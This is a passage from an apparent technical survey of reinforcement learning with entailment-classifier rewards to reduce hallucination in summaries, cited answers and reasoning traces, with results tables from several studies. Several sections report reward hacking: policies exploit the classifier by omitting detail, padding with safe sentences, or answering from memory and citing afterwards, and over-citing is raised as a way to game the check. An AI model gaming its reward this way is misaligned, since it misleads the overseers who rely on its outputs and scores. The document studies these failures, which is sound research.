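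At each step, the policy samples summaries for a batch of 32 articles. The classifier takes each article and its finished summary as input and outputs the character "1" for entailment or "0" otherwise. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to "1". Because the classifier is meant for complete, grammatical text, the policy receives this reward at the token that ends the summary and zero at every earlier token.

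Taking the logarithm makes the reward most sensitive to changes at low probabilities. A probability of 0.99 gives a reward of −0.01, 0.5 gives −0.69 and 0.01 gives −4.61. The policy therefore gains a lot by fixing a summary that the classifier scores near 0, but little by raising a score from 0.9 to 0.99.

The second part of the reward is the KL penalty. For a whole summary y of the article x, the total reward is

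R = (1 − α) · log P(entailment) + α · [log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x)]

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the classifier's score and the penalty. The published formula applies the penalty token by token, but Roit and colleagues found training more stable when they added it up and charged it once for the whole summary.

In the actor-critic update, a token's advantage is a weighted sum of the changes in the critic's prediction from that token onwards, with the actual reward replacing the prediction at the end. The weight falls by 5% with each later token, so a change at the last of 20 tokens has about 38% of its full weight in the first token's advantage. If the critic's prediction drops when the policy writes "for the second year in a row", those words should receive most of the penalty. This improves on plain GRPO, but only if the critic has learned what the classifier rejects.

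A critic that has not learned this yet can do harm, so Roit and colleagues trained only the critic for the first 5,000 of the 20,000 steps. Each run with an 11-billion-parameter policy took about 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU v4 chips, and their search for good settings took 24 runs.

### How far the policy can drift

The choice of α determines how much drift from the anchor a gain in entailment can offset. Suppose the policy rewrites a summary and raises its entailment probability from 0.2 to 0.9, which raises the logarithm by 1.50. At α = 0.1, the reward multiplies this gain by 0.9, giving about 1.35, and subtracts 0.1 for each nat (unit of natural logarithm) of drift. The gain therefore offsets about 13.5 nats. At α = 0.2, the gain is worth 1.20 and the reward subtracts 0.2 per nat, so the gain offsets only about 6 nats.

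Over a 20-token summary, 13.5 nats lets the policy make each token about twice as likely, on average, as the anchor does. Six nats allows an increase of about 35% per token. With the stronger anchor, the policy can still replace a word or drop a phrase, but the penalty for a complete rewrite to which the anchor assigns low probability would usually exceed the gain in reward.

The same trade-off determines where training would end if it could reach the exact optimum. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, give the standard solution for rewards with a KL penalty, in which the best policy multiplies the anchor's probability for each text by an exponential function of its reward. Here the reward is itself a logarithm, so the exponential cancels it and the solution becomes simple:

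π*(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · P(entailment)^((1 − α) / α)

The exponent is 9 at α = 0.1 and 4 at α = 0.2. Suppose the anchor assigns equal probability to two summaries, whose entailment probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2. The best policy would write the first about 410 times as often as the second at α = 0.2, and about 757,000 times as often at α = 0.1. Even a small difference in score matters. If a bare summary scores 0.99 and a more informative one scores 0.9, the best policy at α = 0.1 would write the bare one 2.4 times as often, unless the anchor assigns the informative one enough extra probability to offset this. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula explains why a modest change in α can have a large effect.

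### Results on XSum

Roit and colleagues reported two versions of their policy, one with α = 0.1 and a sampling temperature of 1, and the other with α = 0.2 and a temperature of 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the policy samples from its own probabilities. Lower temperatures make sampling less random by favouring the most likely tokens.

They also tested two ways of using the same classifier without reinforcement learning. In the first, they removed every training example whose reference the classifier rejected, which left 60% of XSum's training set, and trained a summariser on the rest. In the second, they kept all the examples but put a phrase before each article indicating whether the classifier had accepted its reference, so that the model could learn how the two kinds of summary differ. When they tested this model, they always supplied the phrase for accepted summaries.

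| 11-billion-parameter T5 | Entailed, per classifier (%) | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Words also in article (%) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 63.9 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 68.9 | 21.7 |
| Filtered training data | 74.5 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 69.2 | 20.7 |
| Control phrases | 71.6 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 20.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 72.1 | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 54.8 | 41.8 | 75.0 | 17.7 |

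The scores in the first column overstate how well reinforcement learning worked, because the classifier that produced them also supplied the reward. Q², the question-answering method from the TRUE benchmark, was not used in training, so it serves as a held-out check. The Q² score rose by 13.8 points with α = 0.1 and by about two points with either of the other methods. This difference fits the expectation that a model gains more from feedback on its own mistakes than from better use of the references.

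ROUGE-1 fell by 3.6 points with α = 0.1. This drop doesn't by itself show that the summaries got worse, because ROUGE measures overlap with reference summaries, most of which contain unsupported details, and a model that stops inventing such details will match them less often. With α = 0.2, the policy lost only half a point of ROUGE-1 and still gained more on Q² than filtering or control phrases did.

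Copying does not explain the gains. The policy used more words from the article, as a model that invents fewer details would, but it copied them in short stretches. Roit and colleagues measured density, which is close to the average length of those stretches, and it rose only from 0.79 to 0.98. The KL penalty probably helped limit copying. XSum's references are short rewrites of whole articles, so a model trained on them gives a low probability to a sentence lifted from the text, and the KL penalty against that model penalises the policy for producing one.

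There was less to gain on data with cleaner references. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with their authors' own summaries, the classifier already accepted 94.1% of the supervised model's output. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99.4% and Q² from 74.3 to 77.6, while ROUGE-1 and length hardly changed. Without further training, the same policy also scored slightly higher than the supervised model on CNN and Daily Mail articles, at 95.0% compared with 92.5%. On both datasets, it scored higher for consistency than a policy that other researchers had trained on human preferences.

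### What human raters found

Eleven trained raters judged summaries of 100 XSum test articles, with three raters for each summary. They answered yes or no to whether the summary was comprehensible, whether the article supported all of it, whether it captured a main idea of the article, and whether it was concise, with no details beyond the important ones. Their instructions were to answer "no" for any slight deviation.

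| Share of "yes" answers (%) | Comprehensible | Supported | Main idea | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum references | 99.3 | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |
| Supervised training only | 99.0 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Filtered training data | 96.3 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.2 | 98.0 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 | 98.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |

The share of fully supported summaries doubled with α = 0.1. The published margins of error are about five points, but the real ones are wider, because the published ones were calculated as if the 300 answers for each model were independent, when there are three answers about each summary. A difference of 29 points is well outside the wider margins, but the four-point gain from filtering could easily be chance.

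Roit and colleagues expected faithfulness to come at the expense of other qualities, but the most faithful model also did best on main ideas and conciseness. The gain in conciseness makes sense, since raters penalised unnecessary details and the policy had learned to leave details out. The gain on main ideas is harder to explain. Raters were told that a summary could pass with some wrong details, but errors may still have made the main point harder to recognise.

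The study is good evidence that the policy hallucinated less and that its summaries stayed readable and on topic. It could not have detected a loss of useful secondary detail, because a summary that gave only the main idea would pass all four questions.

### Why the classifier was more lenient

The classifier accepted 94.7% of the summaries from the α = 0.1 policy, but only 56.6% were supported according to the raters' answers. Part of this gap comes from the raters' strict instructions. The gap also existed before reinforcement learning, when the figures were 63.9% and 27.3%. If the classifier accepts everything the raters accept, these percentages divide the summaries into three groups: those accepted by both, by the classifier alone, and by neither.

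| Share of summaries (%) | Supervised training only | Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and classifier accept | 27.3 | 56.6 |
| Only the classifier accepts | 36.6 | 38.1 |
| Classifier rejects | 36.1 | 5.3 |

This is only an estimate, because the classifier's figures come from the whole test set and the raters' from 100 articles, but the pattern is clear. Training removed most of the errors that the classifier could detect and left about as many undetected ones as before. As a result, the share of unsupported summaries that the classifier missed rose from about half to almost nine in ten, even though the classifier itself had not changed.

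The classifier's acceptance rate rose by 30.7 points and the raters' by 29.3, so nearly all of the measured improvement was real. A policy that had learned mainly to fool the classifier would have raised the classifier's rate without raising the raters'. For the α = 0.2 policy, the classifier's rate rose by 19.2 points and the raters' by 11.7, so a smaller share of the improvement was real.

Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries from the α = 0.1 policy that a majority of raters had rejected. In 28, the error was local, usually a name, number, place or role that the article did not contain. Five contradicted the article and five contained major hallucinations. The classifier mostly accepted the local errors, which include O'Malley's title.

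*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) gives two similar cases. One summary correctly placed an event in Cardiff, though the source did not establish the location. Another wrongly named a café Waverley. The policy cannot learn to avoid such additions if the classifier accepts them.

### What the policy learned to change

Roit and colleagues also tracked individual summaries during training. Every 4,000 steps, they had the α = 0.2 policy summarise the same 200 validation articles. For 60 of the articles, the classifier's label changed between consecutive checkpoints, usually only once and from "not entailed" to "entailed". They then compared the summaries from before and after the change, some of which differed in more than one way.

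The most common change was an omission, in 27 of the 60. The policy typically kept the main event and the people in it but dropped a place, a time or a cause. One early summary reported two arrests on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy's death at a water park, and the later version mentioned the arrests but not the suspected offence. In 13 cases the policy replaced a specific detail with a broader one. For example, in a summary about two astronauts, it changed "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth".

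In 16 cases the policy changed the claim itself. One summary had quoted a Nigerian official as saying that the militant group Boko Haram was no longer a threat, and the later version had the official denying that the group was behind an attack on a mosque. In another eight, the policy replaced a person or thing in the sentence. This could also go wrong, as when the policy swapped one footballer's name for another's and the classifier rejected a summary it had previously accepted.

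Leaving out a detail improves a summary if the article doesn't support it, but loses information if the article does. The reward doesn't distinguish between these cases, and dropping a supported detail may even raise the score if the classifier had low confidence that the article entailed it. The loss was small in this experiment, at least by length, since the α = 0.2 policy's summaries were only 1.6 tokens shorter than the supervised model's. With α = 0.1 they were four tokens (18%) shorter.

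### Anchor strength, temperature and model size

The 24 runs covered eight values of α, from 0.1 to 0.8, and three temperatures. As expected from a weaker penalty on drift, a lower α gave higher entailment scores, lower ROUGE, and shorter summaries with more words from the article. Roit and colleagues attributed the shorter summaries to the policy learning to avoid inconsistencies by mentioning fewer details.

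A higher temperature during training also raised entailment and lowered ROUGE. The researchers suggest that more random sampling produces more varied summaries, which exposes the policy to more alternatives to the references' style. Unexpectedly, at each value of α, the policies trained at a lower temperature used more words from the article but had lower entailment scores. Word overlap with the source is therefore a poor substitute for the classifier's score when comparing runs. The two main versions differ in both α and temperature, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of α.

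Model size made the greatest difference to stability. Roit and colleagues trained policies with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters, all with the stronger anchor and otherwise identical settings. The classifier's acceptance rate rose for all three. The two larger policies' summaries stayed nearly the same length, but the smallest policy's summaries shrank to half the length of the references, because claiming very little is the easiest way to earn the reward.

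The researchers offer two explanations. A larger policy may be better able to score well on the classifier while staying close to the anchor. A larger anchor may also be more reliable at giving uninformative summaries a low probability, which makes the KL penalty more effective. The researchers chose the training settings for the largest model, which probably contributed too. In the main XSum comparison, another policy with 220 million parameters, trained at a temperature of 0.3, wrote summaries averaging 17.7 tokens, the same as the largest model. Its acceptance rate rose from 52.4% to 79.9% and its Q² score from 36.2 to 46.7.

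In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that bears on the second explanation. They trained a small T5 model of about the same size with the same entailment reward, but kept it close to a fine-tuned teacher model with about three billion parameters instead of to its own starting point. The small model learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on summaries that the small model had written. This gave higher ROUGE-2 scores than the original method, and the summaries were more consistent with the articles than the teacher's were. A small policy thus benefits from a better anchor. However, the experiment does not separate this from the other explanation, because matching a teacher also improves the policy's general ability to summarise.

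### Limitations and later findings

Roit and colleagues name three main limitations. The policy inherits the classifier's biases and cannot learn to avoid errors that the classifier misses. The method needs a good summariser as both its starting point and its anchor. Their best results also required a policy and a classifier with 11 billion parameters each. More capable models have long since replaced T5, so the absolute scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the trade-offs have held up better.

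Later researchers have confirmed that the reward favours short summaries. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues again trained summarisers on ANLI classifiers and got outputs that were too short, even when they combined several classifiers. In *Conditioned Language Policy* (2024), Wang, Kidambi and colleagues used the same balance between reward and anchor on XSum, mostly with policies of 220 million parameters. They observed that the entailment reward favours concise summaries, while ROUGE favours longer, more descriptive ones. In one experiment they made ROUGE 10% of the reward to stop the policy from exploiting the classifier. Adding ROUGE makes the reward depend to a small extent on the reference summary, including its unsupported details, and means the policy can no longer be trained on documents without summaries.

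Finding a good α has become cheaper. Liu and colleagues showed that a developer can train once and then adjust the strength of the anchor while the model is writing. At every token, the method runs both the anchor and the trained policy and combines their raw scores for the next token:

combined score = λ · policy score + (1 − λ) · anchor score

Setting λ to 0 gives the anchor, and setting it to 1 gives the trained policy. Values above 1 approximate a policy trained with a weaker KL penalty. The method is approximate because the exact solution applies to whole texts, not single tokens. In summarisation tests, though, its output agreed well with that of models retrained at each setting. Running two models doubles the computation needed for generation. A developer can avoid this by using the method only to find a promising setting, then retraining once at that setting.

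Liu and colleagues also applied it to hallucination, with a trained PaLM 2 reward model in place of an NLI classifier. The task was to rewrite lists of arguments for and against a proposal as prose without adding anything. One list was about cancelling student debt. Near the anchor, the model added a claim about low-income borrowers. At λ = 2 it rewrote the arguments faithfully. At λ = 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters. This is a single example, but it shows that too weak an anchor can lead to copying as well as short summaries, depending on the task.

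Roit and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and expected their method to improve as classifiers improved. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, argue that individual measures of consistency are still too unreliable to serve as rewards. They instead combine several weak measures to decide which of two similarly worded summaries is better, and discard pairs on which the measures strongly disagree.

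A single score for the whole summary also leaves credit assignment to the critic. This is manageable on XSum, where each summary is one sentence of about 20 tokens. But in a ten-sentence answer, one unsupported claim would lower the reward for the nine sentences that the source supports.

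## Rewarding sentences, citations and reasoning steps

Longer answers give a policy more chances to make an unsupported claim. Suppose 95% of its sentences are supported and the errors are independent. A ten-sentence answer is then fully supported 60% of the time, and a thirty-sentence answer 21% of the time. A strict classifier that takes the whole answer as its hypothesis should reject any answer with an unsupported sentence, whether it has one or ten. A lenient classifier may accept an answer with an unsupported sentence because most of the answer is supported.

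Plain GRPO adds to the problem because it gives every sentence the whole answer's advantage. A supported sentence can become less likely if its answer scores below the group's average, and an unsupported one becomes more likely if the rest of its answer lifts the score above that average. Some of these mistakes cancel out because supported sentences also appear in better answers, but this takes many samples.

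The usual remedy is to score each sentence separately. The developer can then combine the scores into one reward, or apply each score to the tokens in its sentence.

### Combining sentence scores

The reward can be the mean of the sentence scores, their minimum, or an all-or-nothing value that is 1 if every sentence passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer has five sentences, the third of which is unsupported, and a classifier scores them 0.95, 0.90, 0.15, 0.92 and 0.88. The table shows each reward for this answer and four altered versions, with a threshold of 0.5.

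| Version of the answer | Mean | Minimum | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Third sentence partly corrected, now 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Third sentence deleted | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Fourth sentence also unsupported, now 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Five safe sentences added, each 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0 |

The mean of the sentence scores rises with every improvement, so the policy can learn gradually. But it also rises when the policy pads the answer with safe sentences, and one fabrication in a twenty-sentence answer lowers it by at most a twentieth of the maximum reward. Padding does not raise the minimum score, but the minimum is the same for one bad sentence as for two equally bad ones, and a single classifier mistake can determine the whole reward.

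All-or-nothing scoring comes closest to the definition of a faithful text, but it gives no credit for partial corrections and is very sensitive to false rejections. If the classifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences, 23% of fully supported five-sentence answers will fail, as will 40% of ten-sentence ones.

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained an agent that answers medical questions by searching clinical guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and research abstracts. If any claim in the agent's summary of the evidence scores 0.7 or less, the faithfulness reward is −0.5. Otherwise it is the claims' mean score. In the example above, deleting the third sentence would raise the reward from −0.5 to 0.91, while padding the summary or partly correcting that sentence would leave it at −0.5.

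### Rewarding citations

If an answer cites its sources, the classifier can compare each sentence with the passages it cites instead of every document. This shortens the premise, and readers can make the same check.

In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), Huang, Hu and colleagues trained Meta's open model LLaMA-2-7B to answer questions from five retrieved passages and cite them by number. The original model rarely cited anything, so they first fine-tuned it on answers written by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They then used three rewards, each applied to a different kind of token.

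| Reward | What earns it | Value | Token that receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The answer contains an item from a list of key facts | ±0.2 per item | Last token of the answer |
| Citation recall | The cited passages, joined together, entail the sentence | ±0.2 per sentence | Last token of the sentence |
| Citation precision | The cited passage helps to support the sentence | ±0.2 per citation | Closing bracket of the citation |

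Both citation checks used an NLI-trained classifier from the TRUE researchers. Suppose a sentence cites passages 2 and 5, and passage 2 alone entails it. The closing bracket after "2" gets a reward of 0.2, the one after "5" gets -0.2, and the end of the sentence gets 0.2. The policy can therefore learn that the sentence was supported but the citation of passage 5 was unnecessary.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues added up the same rewards and gave the total to the last token of the answer. In the reinforcement-learning runs with PPO, the two versions differ only in which tokens receive the rewards.

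They also tried rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers and learns from the best one by supervised training. The single-reward version chose among 16 complete answers. The fine-grained version kept eight partial answers, sampled two next sentences for each, and continued from the eight best results.

The training data came from three question sets: ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous; QAMPARI, whose answers are lists; and ELI5, whose questions are mostly about how or why something happens. Training used about 3,000 examples in all, and testing used about 1,000 questions from each set. The table gives percentages for the two sets with prose answers.

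| Model | ASQA: correctness | ASQA: citation recall | ASQA: citation precision | ELI5: correctness | ELI5: citation recall | ELI5: citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40.0 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 13.5 | 50.9 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B after imitating ChatGPT | 35.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, single reward | 34.3 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 11.5 | 51.8 | 49.3 |
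| Reinforcement learning, fine-grained | 36.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 11.6 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| Rejection sampling, single reward | 38.0 | 74.9 | 68.5 | 11.6 | 54.1 | 49.0 |
| Rejection sampling, fine-grained | 40.1 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 11.7 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Both methods, single reward | 37.3 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 11.2 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| Both methods, fine-grained | 40.1 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 11.5 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

The models are now obsolete, but the comparison is still useful. With reinforcement learning alone, fine-grained rewards raised citation precision by about two points and barely changed recall. They helped more in rejection sampling, where the fine-grained version could drop a bad sentence before writing the next one. That advantage reflects a better search for good answers as well as better credit assignment. On QAMPARI, training improved citations by only about a point.

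The same automatic checks supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain may reflect the classifier's mistakes. Huang and colleagues also tested the models on ExpertQA, a set of specialists' questions not used in training. The share of sentences supported by their citations, another measure that relies on entailment, rose from 51.3% after imitation to 66.1% with both fine-grained methods, compared with 59.4% for the single reward. A separate estimate of how many claims were true rose only from 83.5% to 83.8%, as expected from a reward for faithfulness.

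Without the citation rewards, a model trained by rejection sampling on ASQA alone covered slightly more of the key facts, but its citation recall fell from 77.7% to 49.5%. Its answers also became longer as it included more facts.

The researchers examined 30 answers from the best model by hand and reported percentages that correspond to 19 citation errors. In 12 of these, the model misread the passages it cited, usually a single passage. Six were unnecessary citations, and in one the model cited the wrong passage number.

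### When the policy gathers its own evidence

An agent that searches for documents also controls the premise its claims are checked against. In MedAgent-R1, a claim's score is the highest entailment probability among the search results it cites, and a claim with no citation scores zero. Keeping the highest score has the same weakness here as with long sources. Chen and colleagues warn that a policy could search many times and attach many citations to each claim until the classifier accepts one by chance.

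They countered this with a small penalty on searches. The full reward is

R = accuracy × gate + 0.5 × faithfulness + 0.2 × relevance − 0.1 × min(searches ÷ 8, 1)

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The gate is 1 if every claim passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Relevance is the share of searches that returned something close to the query. The agent can make up to eight searches per question, and each one carries a penalty of 0.0125.

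Suppose an agent makes three relevant searches. If its answer is correct and its claims score 0.9 on average, the reward is 1.61. If the answer is correct but one claim fails the threshold, the reward is −0.09. A wrong answer with well-supported claims gets 0.61, which is more than the agent gets for a correct answer with one unsupported claim.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the classifier was a DeBERTa model trained on general, medical and scientific NLI data. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.5, rather than the classifier, to count fabricated claims, which they defined as claims with no citation or with citations that did not support them.

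| Training | Accuracy (%) | Fabricated claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 69.6 | 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning for accuracy alone | 74.6 | 31.8 |
| Full reward | 75.1 | 4.7 |
| Full reward without the gate | 75.0 | 12.8 |
| Full reward without the search penalty | 74.9 | 5.8 |

Rewarding the agent only for correct answers nearly doubled its fabrication rate. It had learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. When the researchers replaced its search results with irrelevant ones, its accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 for the agent trained on the full reward. Two physicians checked 300 claims from the two agents and found a similar gap in fabrication, though the sample was chosen to include more suspected fabrications than usual.

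There is less evidence for the over-citing exploit. Removing the search penalty raised fabrication by only 1.1 points, and Chen and colleagues did not show an agent using it. The penalty also addresses over-citing only indirectly, because it limits searches but still lets an agent cite every result it has found. Huang and colleagues' precision reward is more direct, penalizing each citation that does not help.

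### How rewarding answers affects reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can also misstate the source. A reward based only on the final answer does not detect these errors. For *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected step-by-step reasoning from ten models about supplied passages and had people label 2,044 steps in 437 examples. Of the examples with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. The researchers chose examples on which AI judges had disagreed, so this rate may not be typical, but it shows that a correct answer is weak evidence of faithful reasoning.

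They then trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO. One version received a reward only for its answer, and another also received a score for its reasoning steps. Two other language models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, judged what share of the steps were faithful.

| Model | Judge | Before training (%) | Answer reward only (%) | Answer and step rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
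| Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma | 68.2 | 64.8 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma | 74.3 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma | 78.4 | 77.5 | 79.8 |

The answer reward made the smallest and largest models less faithful, though it improved their answers. The 4B model became slightly more faithful. Adding the step reward raised both faithfulness and answer quality at every size.

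The step scorer in this experiment was a Qwen3 model trained on GRACE's labels, not an NLI classifier. Pham and colleagues had also used the Qwen judge to help label the scorer's training data, so the judge is not fully independent.

### FSPO

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, explain why rewarding correct answers gives a poor training signal. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the policy is right once in a hundred attempts, then without a baseline the 99 wrong samples contribute nothing to the update and the correct one contributes a large change. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer is not updated. This explains why training is unstable, but it does not prove that the policy will invent more facts.

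Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) uses Vectara's support checker HHEM-2.1 to compare each reasoning sentence with the supplied evidence. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. The policy's reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the answer is correct.

FSPO then changes the sign of the advantage where necessary, so that supported sentences get a positive advantage and contradicted ones get a negative one. For example, if GRPO gives an answer an advantage of −0.8, contradicted sentences keep that value and supported ones get +0.8. The policy can therefore learn from a good step in a bad answer. Neutral sentences keep the answer's advantage.

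The neutral class is meant for phrases such as "Wait" and "Aha", but it would also include unsupported additions such as the second year of falling profits. If the answer had a positive advantage, FSPO would make that claim more likely. Such additions made up 46.2% of the unfaithful steps in GRACE's questions about Wikipedia passages. How often FSPO makes this mistake depends on how it divides HHEM's single support score into three classes, which Li and Ng do not specify in their description of the reward.

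The training data for FSPO consisted of 2,000 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on HaluEval, which asks a model to tell correct answers from hallucinated ones, rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. FSPO also did better on HaluEval than GRPO with the same averaged reward, which suggests that changing the advantages of individual sentences helped. But recognising hallucinations is a different skill from writing faithfully, so HaluEval is only indirect evidence of how faithfully the policy writes.

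### FaithRL

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the makers of ANLI) introduces FaithRL, a later method for small reasoning models. In the paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave faithful answers to 67.4% of questions about news articles, but only 6% of its reasoning traces were free of unfaithful sentences.

FaithRL first checks the answer. If it is wrong, every token of the reasoning receives −1. If it is right, HHEM-2.1 compares each reasoning sentence with the context, and the tokens of that sentence receive 1 if it is supported and −1 if not, before any penalties. The answer's tokens receive 1 or −1 depending only on whether the answer is correct. Each token's advantage is its reward minus the average reward over all tokens in the group. Unlike FSPO, FaithRL gives no credit for sound steps that lead to a wrong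 answer, but it does penalise unsupported sentences in reasoning that leads to a correct one.

The method also creates comparisons between good and bad steps. When HHEM finds an unsupported sentence, FaithRL cuts the reasoning just before it, keeps the supported beginning and has the policy write a new continuation. Both versions stay in the group. If the original earns R and the new version earns R′, the shared beginning receives an average of (R + R′)/2. Relative to that average, the two endings receive

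original ending: −(R′ − R)/2  new ending: +(R′ − R)/2

The original ending gets a reward of −1 and the new one gets 1, so the beginning they share averages 0 and the rewards differ only for the text after the cut. The policy starts with eight samples per question and ends with 16, because even a trace with no unsupported sentence is paired with a fresh sample.

For the 1.5B model, the new version received a higher reward than the original in 83% of cases. Hallucinations still appeared in 61% of the new versions, compared with 88% of the originals.

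Rewarding a model for every supported sentence encourages it to repeat itself. In an example from Nie and colleagues, the model had to say whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. It repeatedly wrote that Ringo Lam directed *Wild City* and Henri Colpi directed *Codine*. These sentences were supported, but the model never compared the two birth dates.

FaithRL discourages repetition in two ways. For each supported sentence, an embedding model finds the earlier sentence closest in meaning. If their similarity is above 0.9, the reward falls by 0.2 for the first repetition, 0.4 for the second and so on, until it reaches zero. FaithRL also penalises repeated sequences of words when they make up too much of the reasoning.

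The researchers compared FaithRL with FSPO and with a version of GRPO that rewarded only correct answers. Each method used 16 samples per question. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the answers were faithful. The table gives averages over five question-answering datasets. Accuracy is measured by F1, the word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | FSPO | FaithRL |
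|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Faithful answers (%) | 66.2 | 77.3 | 69.5 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | F1 | 44.9 | 38.7 | 54.2 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Faithful answers (%) | 81.3 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | F1 | 60.2 | 63.7 | 61.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Faithful answers (%) | 90.1 | 81.8 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F1 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 73.7 |

FaithRL had the best average on both measures for all three models. For Qwen3-1.7B, though, most of its lead over GRPO in faithfulness comes from GRPO making the model less faithful, and FaithRL's gain over the untrained model is only 1.4 points. The GRPO result for the 1.5B model is odd because training with a reward for correct answers lowered F1. That baseline may have been trained badly, which would exaggerate FaithRL's advantage there.

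The models' reasoning improved more than their answers did. In the 1.5B model's correct responses to questions about news articles, the share of unfaithful reasoning sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. For Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 8.3% to 5.4%.

Most of the benefit came from resampling. Without it, the 1.5B model gave faithful answers 67.2% of the time, only a point more than before training, even though it still received the step rewards and penalties. Removing the guard against similar sentences lowered faithfulness by about two points, and removing the guard against repeated words lowered it by nearly six. Rewarding individual steps may therefore achieve little unless training also includes better alternatives to the policy's bad steps.

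Checking every sentence takes time, but it did not always make training slower. Training Qwen3-1.7B took 29 GPU-hours with FaithRL and 36 with GRPO, because the model generated about an eighth as many tokens with FaithRL. The 1.5B model took longer to train with FaithRL, at 33 GPU-hours compared with 24 for GRPO.

### Should tentative steps count as claims?

A reasoning trace often contains questions, guesses and plans. A plan like "Let me check the dates" makes no claim about the source. A guess like "Perhaps the director was born in France" may be worth checking, but no document entails it if none gives the director's birthplace. Scoring such a guess like a statement in a final answer could teach the policy to stop considering possibilities.

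FaithRL accounts for this problem in its evaluation. When Qwen3-32B checks reasoning sentences, it can label transitions and remarks about the reasoning itself as neutral, and these do not count as hallucinations. The training reward has no neutral label, so a sentence can lose reward even if it would not count as a hallucination in the evaluation. When Nie and colleagues counted only the sentences that most affected the answer, 39.1% of the 1.5B model's traces were faithful, compared with 6% when they counted every sentence. Many of the sentences flagged as unfaithful were therefore not central to the answer.

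Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained a search agent with rewards at two points in its reasoning rather than for every sentence. One reward checked whether the agent's thoughts after a search used the results, and the other checked whether its final answer followed from its last thoughts. For the first check, they trained a language model on another model's judgements. For the second, they tried an NLI model, but it often rejected coherent reasoning because the answers were only a few words long, so they simply tested whether the answer appeared in the reasoning.

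Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower when they rewarded faithfulness too early. When they rewarded faithful use of search results from the start, the agent gave exactly correct answers to 43.3% of questions on average. When they rewarded only correct answers for the first pass through the data and then phased in the faithfulness reward, accuracy rose to 44.7%, but faithful use of search results fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. They think the early reward discouraged the agent from exploring different strategies. The accuracy difference is small, but it is what one would expect if the reward suppressed useful guesses.

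But there is also evidence that unsupported steps reflect real misunderstandings. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unfaithful steps in answers that a model had otherwise got right. The 1.5B model got 59.5% of these questions wrong and Qwen3-1.7B got 48.8% wrong. These rates are inflated, because the researchers kept only the hardest of five questions for each case. On the same kind of question, however, 65.5% of the 1.5B model's answers were faithful after training with FaithRL, compared with 52.9% after GRPO and 40.5% before training.

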